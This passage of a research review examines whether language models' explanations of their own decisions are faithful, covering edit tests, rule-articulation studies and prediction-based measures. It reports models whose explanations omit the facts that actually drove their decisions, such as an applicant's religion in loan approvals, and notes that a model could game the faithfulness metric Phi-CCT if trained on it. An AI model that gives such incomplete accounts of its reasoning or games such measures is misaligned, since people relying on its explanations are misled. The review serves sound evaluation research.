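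A second control would use steps that someone else wrote. If a lawyer's steps, or another model's, reproduced Gemini's answers just as well, Gemini's list would describe the task and reveal little about Gemini. Das and colleagues came close to running this control, because they gave each model the other's steps. But they compared the resulting answers with those of the model that had written the steps, so a low overlap could simply mean that Gemini and Llama disagree with each other. It would be more informative to keep the model fixed and change only the steps. For the two legal tasks, the published ratios contain enough information to work out the overall scores:

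| Task | Model answering | First run | With its own steps | With the other model's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian statutes | Gemini | 0.291 | 0.297 | 0.277 |
| Indian statutes | Llama | 0.326 | 0.298 | 0.311 |
| Human rights | Gemini | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.392 |
| Human rights | Llama | 0.411 | 0.428 | 0.395 |

In three of the four rows, the other model's steps came closer to reproducing the first score than the model's own steps did, though the difference is tiny in the human rights rows. Overall scores are a rough measure, and the case-by-case comparison is missing. Still, these results don't suggest that a model's description of itself fits it better than another model's description does.

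In two of the 16 cases in the original comparison, a model's steps reproduced its first answers better when another model followed them. On the Reddit mental health posts, Gemini's first answers matched those of Llama following Gemini's steps (0.73) better than those of Gemini following them (0.62). The same happened with Google shares. In the other 14 cases, the overlap was higher when the model that wrote the steps also followed them, as expected if each model simply tends to repeat its own answers. Whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider does not is a separate question, and testing it requires including questions about models in general.

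The prompts make the results harder to interpret. For share prices, the third prompt repeated the original instructions almost word for word before adding the steps, so a model could ignore the steps and still do what it had done the first time.

Das and colleagues also did not ask laypeople to read the descriptions. One of Gemini's health procedures mentions "bag-of-words", "TF-IDF" and support vector machines, which are machine-learning terms that a doctor would probably need explained.

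Finally, Das and colleagues looked for signs of the same steps in what they call the model's "intrinsic reasoning". Using a method from earlier work, they started a reply with each of the ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue. Some of these replies contain reasoning that the usual reply leaves out. In the published example, about someone who wants to postpone an exam, the model picks out phrases such as "i just dont feel ready", notes their negative tone and chooses anxiety. The researchers matched this by hand to a step about extracting phrases that convey particular feelings.

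This check adds little. The researchers lacked computing power, so they used a Llama model with 1 billion adjustable numbers instead of the one with 70 billion from the main experiment. The step in the example also came from Gemini's description. When one model's reasoning resembles another model's steps, the task is the more likely reason, since almost anyone sorting posts by mood would look for emotional phrases.

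### When the researchers know the rule

ReQuesting has no answer key, because no one knows which procedure Gemini used. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans created one by choosing the rule first. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, contains short strings of words labelled true or false according to rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". A model sees labelled examples and has to label a new string, then state the rule or choose it from two options.

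A model might learn a rule that is only close to the intended one, so Sherburn and colleagues added trick inputs. For a rule about the word "receive", one string contained the misspelling "recieve", and for a rule about "paris", another contained "parisian". A model that labels these correctly is probably using something very close to the intended rule, but there is no guarantee. A rule that also accepted an invented word such as "zyrpluk" would fit every test that didn't include that word.

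The test used the three kinds of rule each model handled best. GPT-4 labelled 93% of the trick inputs correctly and stated the rule correctly 72% of the time. GPT-3 labelled 90% correctly but stated the rule correctly only 7% of the time.

Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten kinds of rule until it labelled at least 95% of strings correctly, including trick ones. When they asked it to state the rules in its own words, it got none of 200 right. After further training on correct explanations of the other rules, it still got none right for seven of the ten kinds. The model could evidently follow a simple procedure reliably without being able to describe it. But the training may have caused part of the failure, since GPT-3 had just seen hundreds of examples where the only correct replies were "True" and "False".

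Failures are easier to interpret here than in ReQuesting. If a model's answers follow the "lizard" rule and it writes a different rule that doesn't fit them, the description is wrong, not just vague. Successes are still ambiguous, because GPT-4 could see the labelled examples when it stated the rule and could have worked it out from them, as any reader could. Sherburn and colleagues found that a person needs only 16 examples to identify even the hardest rule in the set. They call a high score "necessary but insufficient" for a faithful self-explanation.

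In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 choices, such as between two flats, made by 100 imaginary people who each gave different weight to features of the options. The models then reported those weights with moderate accuracy. Because the weights came from training, the researchers could check the reports against known values, and the models could not simply read the weights off examples in the prompt.

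### Later tests of stated procedures

Das and colleagues told the model to follow its own description. More recent work compares a model's description with its ordinary behaviour. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a test in which models state their safety policy for 45 categories of harmful request. Each model has to say whether it refuses by default, when it refuses or complies, and whether the phrasing of a request matters. The prompt calls for "concrete, testable criteria", rules out answers such as "context matters", and includes a warning that the model's actual responses will be tested afterwards. A claim such as "I refuse when the request names a private person" could be disproved with a few requests, unlike an instruction such as "Analyze the statutes".

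*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the same idea to principles. It borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. The two often differ, partly because people report what they would like to be true of themselves. The study compares the principles a model states in reply to general questions with the choices it makes in detailed scenarios. Mayne and colleagues instead have an observer use a model's explanation to predict its answers to related questions, so the model doesn't have to follow its own account.

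Other work tests how well a model carries out a procedure separately from how good the procedure is. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) uses simple arithmetic procedures that an ordinary program can also run. The program gives the correct value after each step, so a tester can find exactly where the model goes wrong. This method would not work for Gemini's legal steps, because a program cannot calculate a correct value for a step like "Identify the relevant area of law."

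Researchers can also build the general description themselves. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) starts from explanations of single decisions, each listing the reasons for the decision and the considerations against it. An algorithm then checks these explanations and combines them into general rules. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive rules from the model's internal calculations instead of its own words. Across six yes-or-no tasks, rules with a single variable reproduced 76.7% of a model's decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%. These rules can run without the original model, so the model can't revert to its usual method as Gemini did with the Python program.

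None of these methods shows whether the process that wrote a description was related to the process that made the decision. Sherburn and colleagues suggested looking inside the model for parts used in both describing and deciding, and Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) have since done something similar in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They fine-tuned models to make decisions according to preferences that the training never stated. Some models began to report these preferences accurately without being trained to. The researchers then estimated how much each part of a model contributed to deciding and to reporting. The two patterns of contribution were significantly more alike in models with accurate reports than in the others. This is much stronger evidence than matching two pieces of text by hand, but it comes from a controlled setting with learned preferences, and a five-step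 account of a legal decision would be much harder to trace.

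## Do self-explanations name the facts that changed the decision?

An explanation of a specific case is easier to test than a list of general steps, because a tester can change one fact in the case and see whether the decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 decide on loan applications. The model rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio in both explanations, but called it an insurmountable problem in the rejection and considered it outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either explanation.

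This is an edit test, which changes the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the change when, and only when, it altered the decision. It has four steps:

1. Give the model the original case and record its decision.
2. Change one thing, for example by inserting a word or by removing or replacing a fact.
3. Give the model the edited case in a new conversation and record the new decision and explanation.
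4. Sort the result by whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions the edit.

If the decision changed but the explanation omits the edited fact, the explanation is incomplete. If the decision stayed the same but the explanation gives the edited fact as a reason, it may be unsound, though a fact can influence a decision without changing it. The other two combinations are consistent with a faithful explanation.

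One pair of applications proves little, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore ran 2,500 applications in both versions. Belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed between versions, only 12.4% of responses gave religion as a reason. A bank officer reading the explanations one at a time could not spot this pattern.

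The study tested seven models on decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. Another language model proposed which facts to vary, so the researchers didn't have to guess them in advance. In hiring, several models favoured women by about three to five points, and one, QwQ-32B, favoured applicants with better Spanish by four. The study counts such a preference as unstated if the model cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. It uses "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, fair or not. Better Spanish, for example, may be a good reason to interview someone.

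### From planted hints to inserted words

Edit tests of this kind grew out of two papers from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted hints in prompts. Some prompts included an answer suggested by the user. Others included worked examples whose right answer was always option A, or wording that encouraged the model to rely on a stereotype. An explanation failed if it didn't mention a hint that had changed the model's answer.

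Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, give the example of a user who asks whether 3! is 3 or 6 and suggests 3. The model writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3 without mentioning the suggestion. They object that a model might not recognise a hint as a hint, and so should not be expected to report it. Even if this excuses the model, the reader still gets a false account of where the answer came from.

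Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted ordinary words instead. In one task, a model decides whether a text implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, one text described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the statement was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the text left this open and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "a suit" to "a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", which is correct, but the explanation was "A man is not a tall person" and did not mention "blue".

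Atanasova and colleagues tried several insertions in each case, some random and some from a model trained to find words that would change the answer. Depending on the task and model, 31% to 59% of cases had at least one insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. They warn against reading this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, since they were searching for failures. Their models were also versions of T5, a small model by later standards, trained to imitate explanations written by people.

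### Why counting mentions is not enough

The simplest score for such a test is the share of answer-changing edits that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation, which wouldn't show the reader what mattered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still scores explanations this way. It counts missing mentions after random insertions and treats edits that leave the answer unchanged as uninformative, even though those edits would reveal a model that mentions everything.

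Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, use both kinds of edit. Their measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each edit: whether it changed the answer, and whether the new explanation mentions it. Suppose a tester makes 100 edits with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
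| Answer unchanged | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

To get the correlation, multiply the two counts that a faithful model would make large, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

(15 × 72 − 5 × 8) ÷ √(20 × 80 × 23 × 77) = 1,040 ÷ 1,683 ≈ 0.62

A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every edit that changed the answer and no others. A correlation of 0 would mean that mentions carried no information about which edits changed the answer. Suppose a wordier model mentions 18 of the 20 edits that changed the answer and 72 of the 80 that did not. It mentions 90% of the edits that changed the answer, compared with the other model's 75%, but its correlation is 0 because it also mentions 90% of the edits that made no difference.

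*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, introduced the correlation in a finer form that measured how far an edit, such as changing "horses" to "joyous horses", moved the probability of each possible answer, even if the top answer stayed the same. Many companies do not release those probabilities, but Phi-CCT needs only the answers. In the later study, it accounted for 92% of the variation in the original measure.

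Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with 20,000 word insertions on each of three tasks, keeping only the 5% of edited sentences that another model rated most natural. Qwen2.5-72B, a large model that anyone can download, mentioned the insertion that changed its answer in one example but not in another. In the first, a teacher warned her students to be quiet in a museum, and the statement was that she wanted them to enjoy the trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the answer from "left open" to "contradiction", and the explanation mentioned exultant enjoyment. In the second, an older man was sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and the statement was that the man was outdoors. After "greyish" was inserted before "building", the model went from 99.8% sure that the text left this open to 93.8% sure that the text implied it, but its explanation mentioned only the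 sweeping.

No human reader would guess that the colour of a building could change the model's decision. Checking explanations against common sense would not reveal this effect, since sweeping the ground is a good reason to think a man is outdoors.

Larger models scored better within each family, and models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other kinds of tasks. On common-sense questions, a good model probably uses the reasons that people find convincing, so its explanations can be both plausible and faithful. But if a lender's model relies on religion, an explanation that people find convincing would probably leave religion out, which would make it unfaithful.

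Phi-CCT has its own weakness, since it depends on how often edits change the answer. Suppose the model in the table still mentions 75% of the edits that matter and 10% of those that don't, but only 20 edits in 1,000 change the answer. The correlation drops from 0.62 to 0.29, because the model now mentions far more edits that don't matter than edits that do. Such imbalances are common. On one task, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer, which is partly why short explanations scored better than thorough ones.

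Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, F-AUROC, which uses only the two rates. It combines results from explanations of different lengths and ranges from 0.5, when mentions carry no information, to 1. For explanations of a single length, it is the average of the share of important edits mentioned and the share of harmless edits left out. That gives (0.75 + 0.90) ÷ 2, or about 0.83, no matter how rare the important edits are.

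A model could learn to exploit either measure. The inserted words were all adjectives and adverbs, so a model could raise its score by writing explanations made up almost entirely of adjectives and adverbs. This is a risk if developers use Phi-CCT as a reward in training.

### Changing whole facts

People usually want to know whether a fact such as an applicant's sex or a patient's symptoms affected the answer, rather than a single adjective, and a description may express such a fact in several words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the facts in each question and rewrite the question with one of them removed or replaced. They collected 50 responses to each version from three models. For each fact, they measured how far the model's answers shifted when the fact changed and how often the explanations cited it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the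 correlation between these two measures, from −1 to 1.

The paper opens with the nursing applicants described earlier, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, the model preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned sex, but the reasons they gave changed with the preferred applicant. One praised the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and another credited the older woman with life experience.

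The main experiments used 30 questions designed to bring out social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give the range in which the true score lies with 90% probability, according to the study's statistical model.

| Model | Bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
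| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model did best on both, which seems to contradict the finding that more capable models are more faithful. But the ranges are so wide that the order of the three models could easily be due to chance. The bias questions also differ from the common-sense tasks because they are designed to give the model a respectable reason to cite in place of the real one.

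The individual questions are more informative than the scores. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always declined to choose, and the two GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's incomes, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, even though the actions were just as ambiguous. The mention of income had apparently triggered the caution that developers train into their models, and the explanations omitted this. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question. It always cited the men's tasks, which hardly affected its answers, and never their incomes, which affected them most.

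For the medical questions, the researchers only removed facts, because it is hard to say how a small change in a clinical measurement should affect the decision. One question was about a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The fact that she was alert and oriented on arrival influenced Claude's choice of treatment more than any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. A doctor would see nothing odd in those explanations, because vital signs are sensible to cite.

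### Can a model name the change that would reverse its answer?

In the tests described so far, the researcher chose the edit. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues instead let five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families choose, then checked their choices. They asked each model for edits that would reverse its answer and for the words it could not answer without, then asked the question again with the altered text. They discarded cases where the first answer was wrong.

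No form of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. For film reviews, edits meant to reverse the model's answer worked best for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and reviews in which the model had itself blanked out words for Falcon 40B. Results also varied by task for a single model. The larger Llama 2's edits were consistently faithful only on film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only on simple story questions and on judging whether one text follows from another. A user could hardly know in advance which kind of explanation to ask for. These models are old, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt might have produced better explanations.

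An edit that reverses the answer can still be a poor explanation if it changes far more than it needs to. To measure this, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used cases with only two to four facts, such as a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They collected the model's prediction for every combination of values, which gave 1,936 imaginary heart patients, 1,600 houses and 1,920 people whose income the model had to guess. They could then look up the smallest change that would reverse any answer and compare it with the change the model proposed.

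When asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the seven models usually gave one that worked. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but it overshot badly, on average by 16% of the data's range for incomes, 42% for houses and 50% for heart patients. Asked what would push a house above $1.5 million, it proposed the biggest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. That answer is correct but useless, because it doesn't show how small a change would have been enough. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9% of the proposals were the smallest possible change.

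When the researchers then asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of proposals that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The share that matched the smallest change exactly rose to 14.9% on average, and no model got above 32% on any task. Proposing too small a change is more dangerous than proposing too large a one, because a patient might hear that lowering their blood pressure to a certain figure would have put them at low risk when the model would still have rated the risk as high.

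Given four altered houses, o3 always picked the one closest to the original, so arithmetic was not the main problem. For Llama 3.3 70B on incomes, 91% of the failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable predictions were not to blame either, at least in that case. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote while working on house prices. The model compared the sizes of possible changes competently, but it never tried to predict its own answer to them, and it often wrote as if some other model had made the prediction. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

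### An edit that should make no difference

A tester can also change something irrelevant and check whether the model's account of itself stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, did this with models' reports about their own state. These reports are not reasons for a decision, but they raise the same doubt. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new error message. At each step, the model rated how unpleasant its state was, from 1 to 7.

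Some runs included a tool described as clearing "internal caches" and returning the system to a neutral state. It only sent a message that the reset was complete. After a model used it, the rating fell by 1.17 points on average, with drops ranging from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini, though the task was still impossible. A tool that only checked the system's status lowered ratings by 0.57 points at most. The soothing description followed by a plain message had about the same effect as the full version. Ratings still dropped for Gemini and Grok when they were told to ignore such language and report only on progress. Claude never used the tool when given that instruction.

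Szeider allows that the reports may be text that fits the story in the prompt, or that the description may have changed the model's processing, as a sugar pill can reduce pain, and the reports may have reflected that change. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, someone who took the lower rating as a sign that the work was going better would be wrong.

### Objections to edit tests

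Many edits produce unnatural text, such as a sentence about exultantly enjoying a field trip. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that strange input can cause strange behaviour, such as refusals, that is poor evidence of how models behave in normal use. Atanasova and colleagues add that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text. Filtering out the oddest sentences helps, as does rewriting whole facts or comparing pairs of real cases, but odd combinations still get through. One of Arcuschin's loan applicants, for example, was a Hindu named Miguel Garcia, which is unusual but possible. If an odd word changes the answer and the explanation omits it, the explanation has still failed, but it is unclear how often similar failures happen with ordinary input.

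Changing one fact at a time can miss facts that work together. If an application gives both a graduation year and an age, deleting the age changes little, because the model can work it out from the graduation year. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they're lying?* acknowledges that Matton's method can underestimate closely linked facts in this way, and identifies editing several facts at once as a future improvement. The number of tests grows quickly, since ten facts make 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted facts. A tester can still try the pairs that seem most likely to matter. Missing some combinations is no reason to doubt an edit that did reverse the decision.

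Asking a model to explain its decision may change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which such requests affected accuracy. A tester can avoid this by getting the decision first and asking for the reasons in a later message. But if a bank always asks for both together, the tester should do the same, because its customers receive decisions made that way.

Parcalabescu and Frank make a more basic objection. These tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they measure whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanation matches its internal process. A model could compute its answer and its explanation in very different ways and still produce matching text. They call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. When they ran several tests on the same 11 models, the results differed widely, which casts doubt on whether the tests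 all measure the same thing. They also found no clear link between a model's size and its consistency, whereas Siegel and colleagues found one with many more models.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. It does not require changing the input's meaning. They describe it, too, as a measure of consistency, though one a step closer to the model's workings.

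Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, checked the tests by creating cases where they knew the true reason. They altered one copy of a model so that it treated the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treated her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no" when asked if she is a singer, but for different reasons, so a good test should score the explanation that fits the copy higher. All seven tests, including word insertion, often did no better than chance. The study used two fairly small models and mostly explanations that the researchers had supplied, so it doesn't show that edit tests always fail, but it is a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof that an explanation gives the true reason.

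The objection is much weaker when an explanation fails the test. If adding a sentence about religion reliably turns rejections into approvals, religion affects the decision, whatever the model's internal calculation looks like. An explanation that doesn't mention religion therefore omits a cause, which is usually what matters to an applicant or a regulator.

Because the tests are weak, Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge self-explanations by whether they help people to act. They suggest three uses: putting the results of other explanation tools into plain words, giving a human decision-maker arguments to weigh, and offering several points of view on a disputed question. They add that no one can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so some of these uses still require the tests. A doctor can check an argument about a diagnosis against medical knowledge, whatever its source, but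 a borrower told that a smaller debt would have got her the loan can only find out by having someone run the application again with a smaller debt.

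## Do self-explanations help a reader predict what the model will do next?

People often want an explanation so that they can predict the model's next decision. A doctor who knows why a model flagged one patient hopes to foresee which others it will flag, and a rejected borrower wants to know what kind of application would succeed. A prediction test measures how much a self-explanation helps with this, while an edit test checks whether the explanation mentions a fact. In a prediction test, a reader sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The difference in accuracy is the benefit of the explanation. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers.

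### Expectations the model does not meet

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea to explanations that language models write in their own words. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In a real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. This explanation is sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there as well, and GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

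To test how well explanations predict a model's other answers, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer yes/no general-knowledge questions and explain their answers. Language models then wrote ten related questions for each explanation, and three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. When an explanation implied an answer, GPT-3.5 gave that answer about 77% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 81% to 84% of the time. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, the match rate was only 38%, so the test can distinguish very bad explanations from ordinary ones.

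Other people rated how plausible the explanations were. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.01 with the accuracy of the predictions, although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39). Plausible explanations were therefore no better a guide to the model's next answer than implausible ones.

A match rate of 80% is 30 points better than a coin toss would achieve on these questions, but a reader who saw only the model's first answer might also do much better than chance. Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people predict without the explanation, so their figures cannot show how much it helped.

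### Measuring the gain

The heart patient at the start comes from a study by Mayne and colleagues, who made that comparison for 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Three datasets were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), and three concerned whether employees would leave, whether people would earn over $50,000 and whether bank customers would open a savings deposit. The seventh consisted of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In the other six, each pair consisted of two existing entries that differed in one or two facts.

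Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as readers. Their accuracy without an explanation varied from model to model, so a fair score has to allow for how much room there was to improve. Mayne and colleagues call theirs normalized simulatability gain:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise readers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the score is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third. A rise from 50% to 60% is also ten points but removes only a fifth of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means readers did worse with the explanations.

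All 18 models scored above zero, from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The table shows ten of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading |
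|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
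| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves worst. The gain rose with every step in size among the Qwen models, but among the Gemma models it peaked at the second-smallest, and the Claude, GPT and Gemini models showed no clear trend. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made little difference.

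No explanation could have raised the normalized gain to 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest achievable gain by asking two models each question many times. A reader who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach 78%, compared with 36% using the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Most of the shortfall from 100% is therefore not due to randomness in the models' answers.

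The models also rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. With Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised prediction accuracy by 17 points when the model reported high confidence, 9 when medium and 3 when low. The GPT and Gemini models also had larger gains at high confidence than at medium. But across all 18 models, high-confidence answers were correct no more often than medium-confidence ones.

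### When the stated principle fails

The normalized gain varied widely by subject. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the driving dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse (−30% for Gemma 3 12B).

In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes could continue straight into a concrete barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing against a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that holding the current course "is generally preferred over swerving" into people outside the car. When the men and women traded places, it swerved, though a reader of that explanation would have expected it to continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after citing a principle of not actively causing harm.

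Both models spared the women both times, which their stated principle can't explain. Each model answered each version only once, so either could have changed its answer by chance. But a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted wrongly.

On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation. They were about equally common whether or not race, sex or age differed, so sex and race were not the usual source of these failures. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white executive who had never married and a low one for a Black executive who was divorced but otherwise identical. Its first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status.

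The label "highly misleading" covers every case where all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation, including cases where they would have been wrong without it. The 5% to 15% of explanations in this group were useless for the prediction at hand, but not all of them turned a right prediction into a wrong one.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation could help simply by telling the reader more about the subject. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They limited this comparison to the three best models in each family.

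GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her employer. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her having worked there for less than three years, while Sonnet stressed that her pay was low and her job junior for her age and degree. Both models also made a prediction about a related employee, who had a higher degree and had worked there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's second answer correctly when they used that model's explanation of the first, and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

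Across the five model families, a model's own explanations gave readers a normalized gain of 30% to 36% in predicting its behavior, compared with 28% to 33% for explanations from other models. The advantage of self-explanations was consistent but small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model had written the explanation. Much of what readers learned was evidently not specific to the model they were predicting.

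Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks. The comparison is a weak test of this because the other models were explaining their own answers, not the first model's, and had not studied its past decisions. An observer that had studied those decisions and tried to explain the first model might have eliminated the advantage.

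The reasoning a model writes before answering can also help a reader predict other models' answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested whether a machine reader could use an explanation of one answer about a short encyclopedia passage to predict the answer to a second question about the same passage. Chains of thought increased the reader's exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written after the answer. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of two other models' answers by an average of 18. In one example, the model reasoned that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the second question asked when that office was founded. The reader needed to know almost nothing about the model to predict that it would decline to answer.

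Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen models, the explanation written for the user was more useful for predicting the model's behavior than the full reasoning, which was about five times as long.

### What happened when people made the predictions

Mayne and colleagues used only machines as readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people. The 28 volunteers were students. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. They predicted GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Each time, they had to make a guess, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and write a sentence or so about how they had decided.

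One starting question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, because Oscars are awards with a different purpose and differ from pins in shape and weight. The related question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone altered them to the standard size, shape and weight. GPT-4 had not ranked its reasons, so a reader could not tell whether removing one would change its answer.

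With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Hong and Roth describe this as a modest improvement in accuracy but report no significance test. A rough one is easy to do. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so the rise amounts to about 14 more correct ones. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

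√(0.614 × 0.386 ÷ 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +7 points, so the data fit a useful gain, no gain or a small loss.

This calculation is approximate. Each person made many predictions and each starting question had seven follow-ups, so the predictions were not fully independent and the true interval could be wider. Comparing each person's predictions before and after could make the test more sensitive. Even then, 14 extra correct predictions would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Hong and Roth do not report that number.

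The volunteers became far more confident, with little or no improvement in accuracy. The explanations may not account for all of the rise in confidence, because they always came in the second phase, when the volunteers had already seen the questions once. Familiarity alone could have made them surer.

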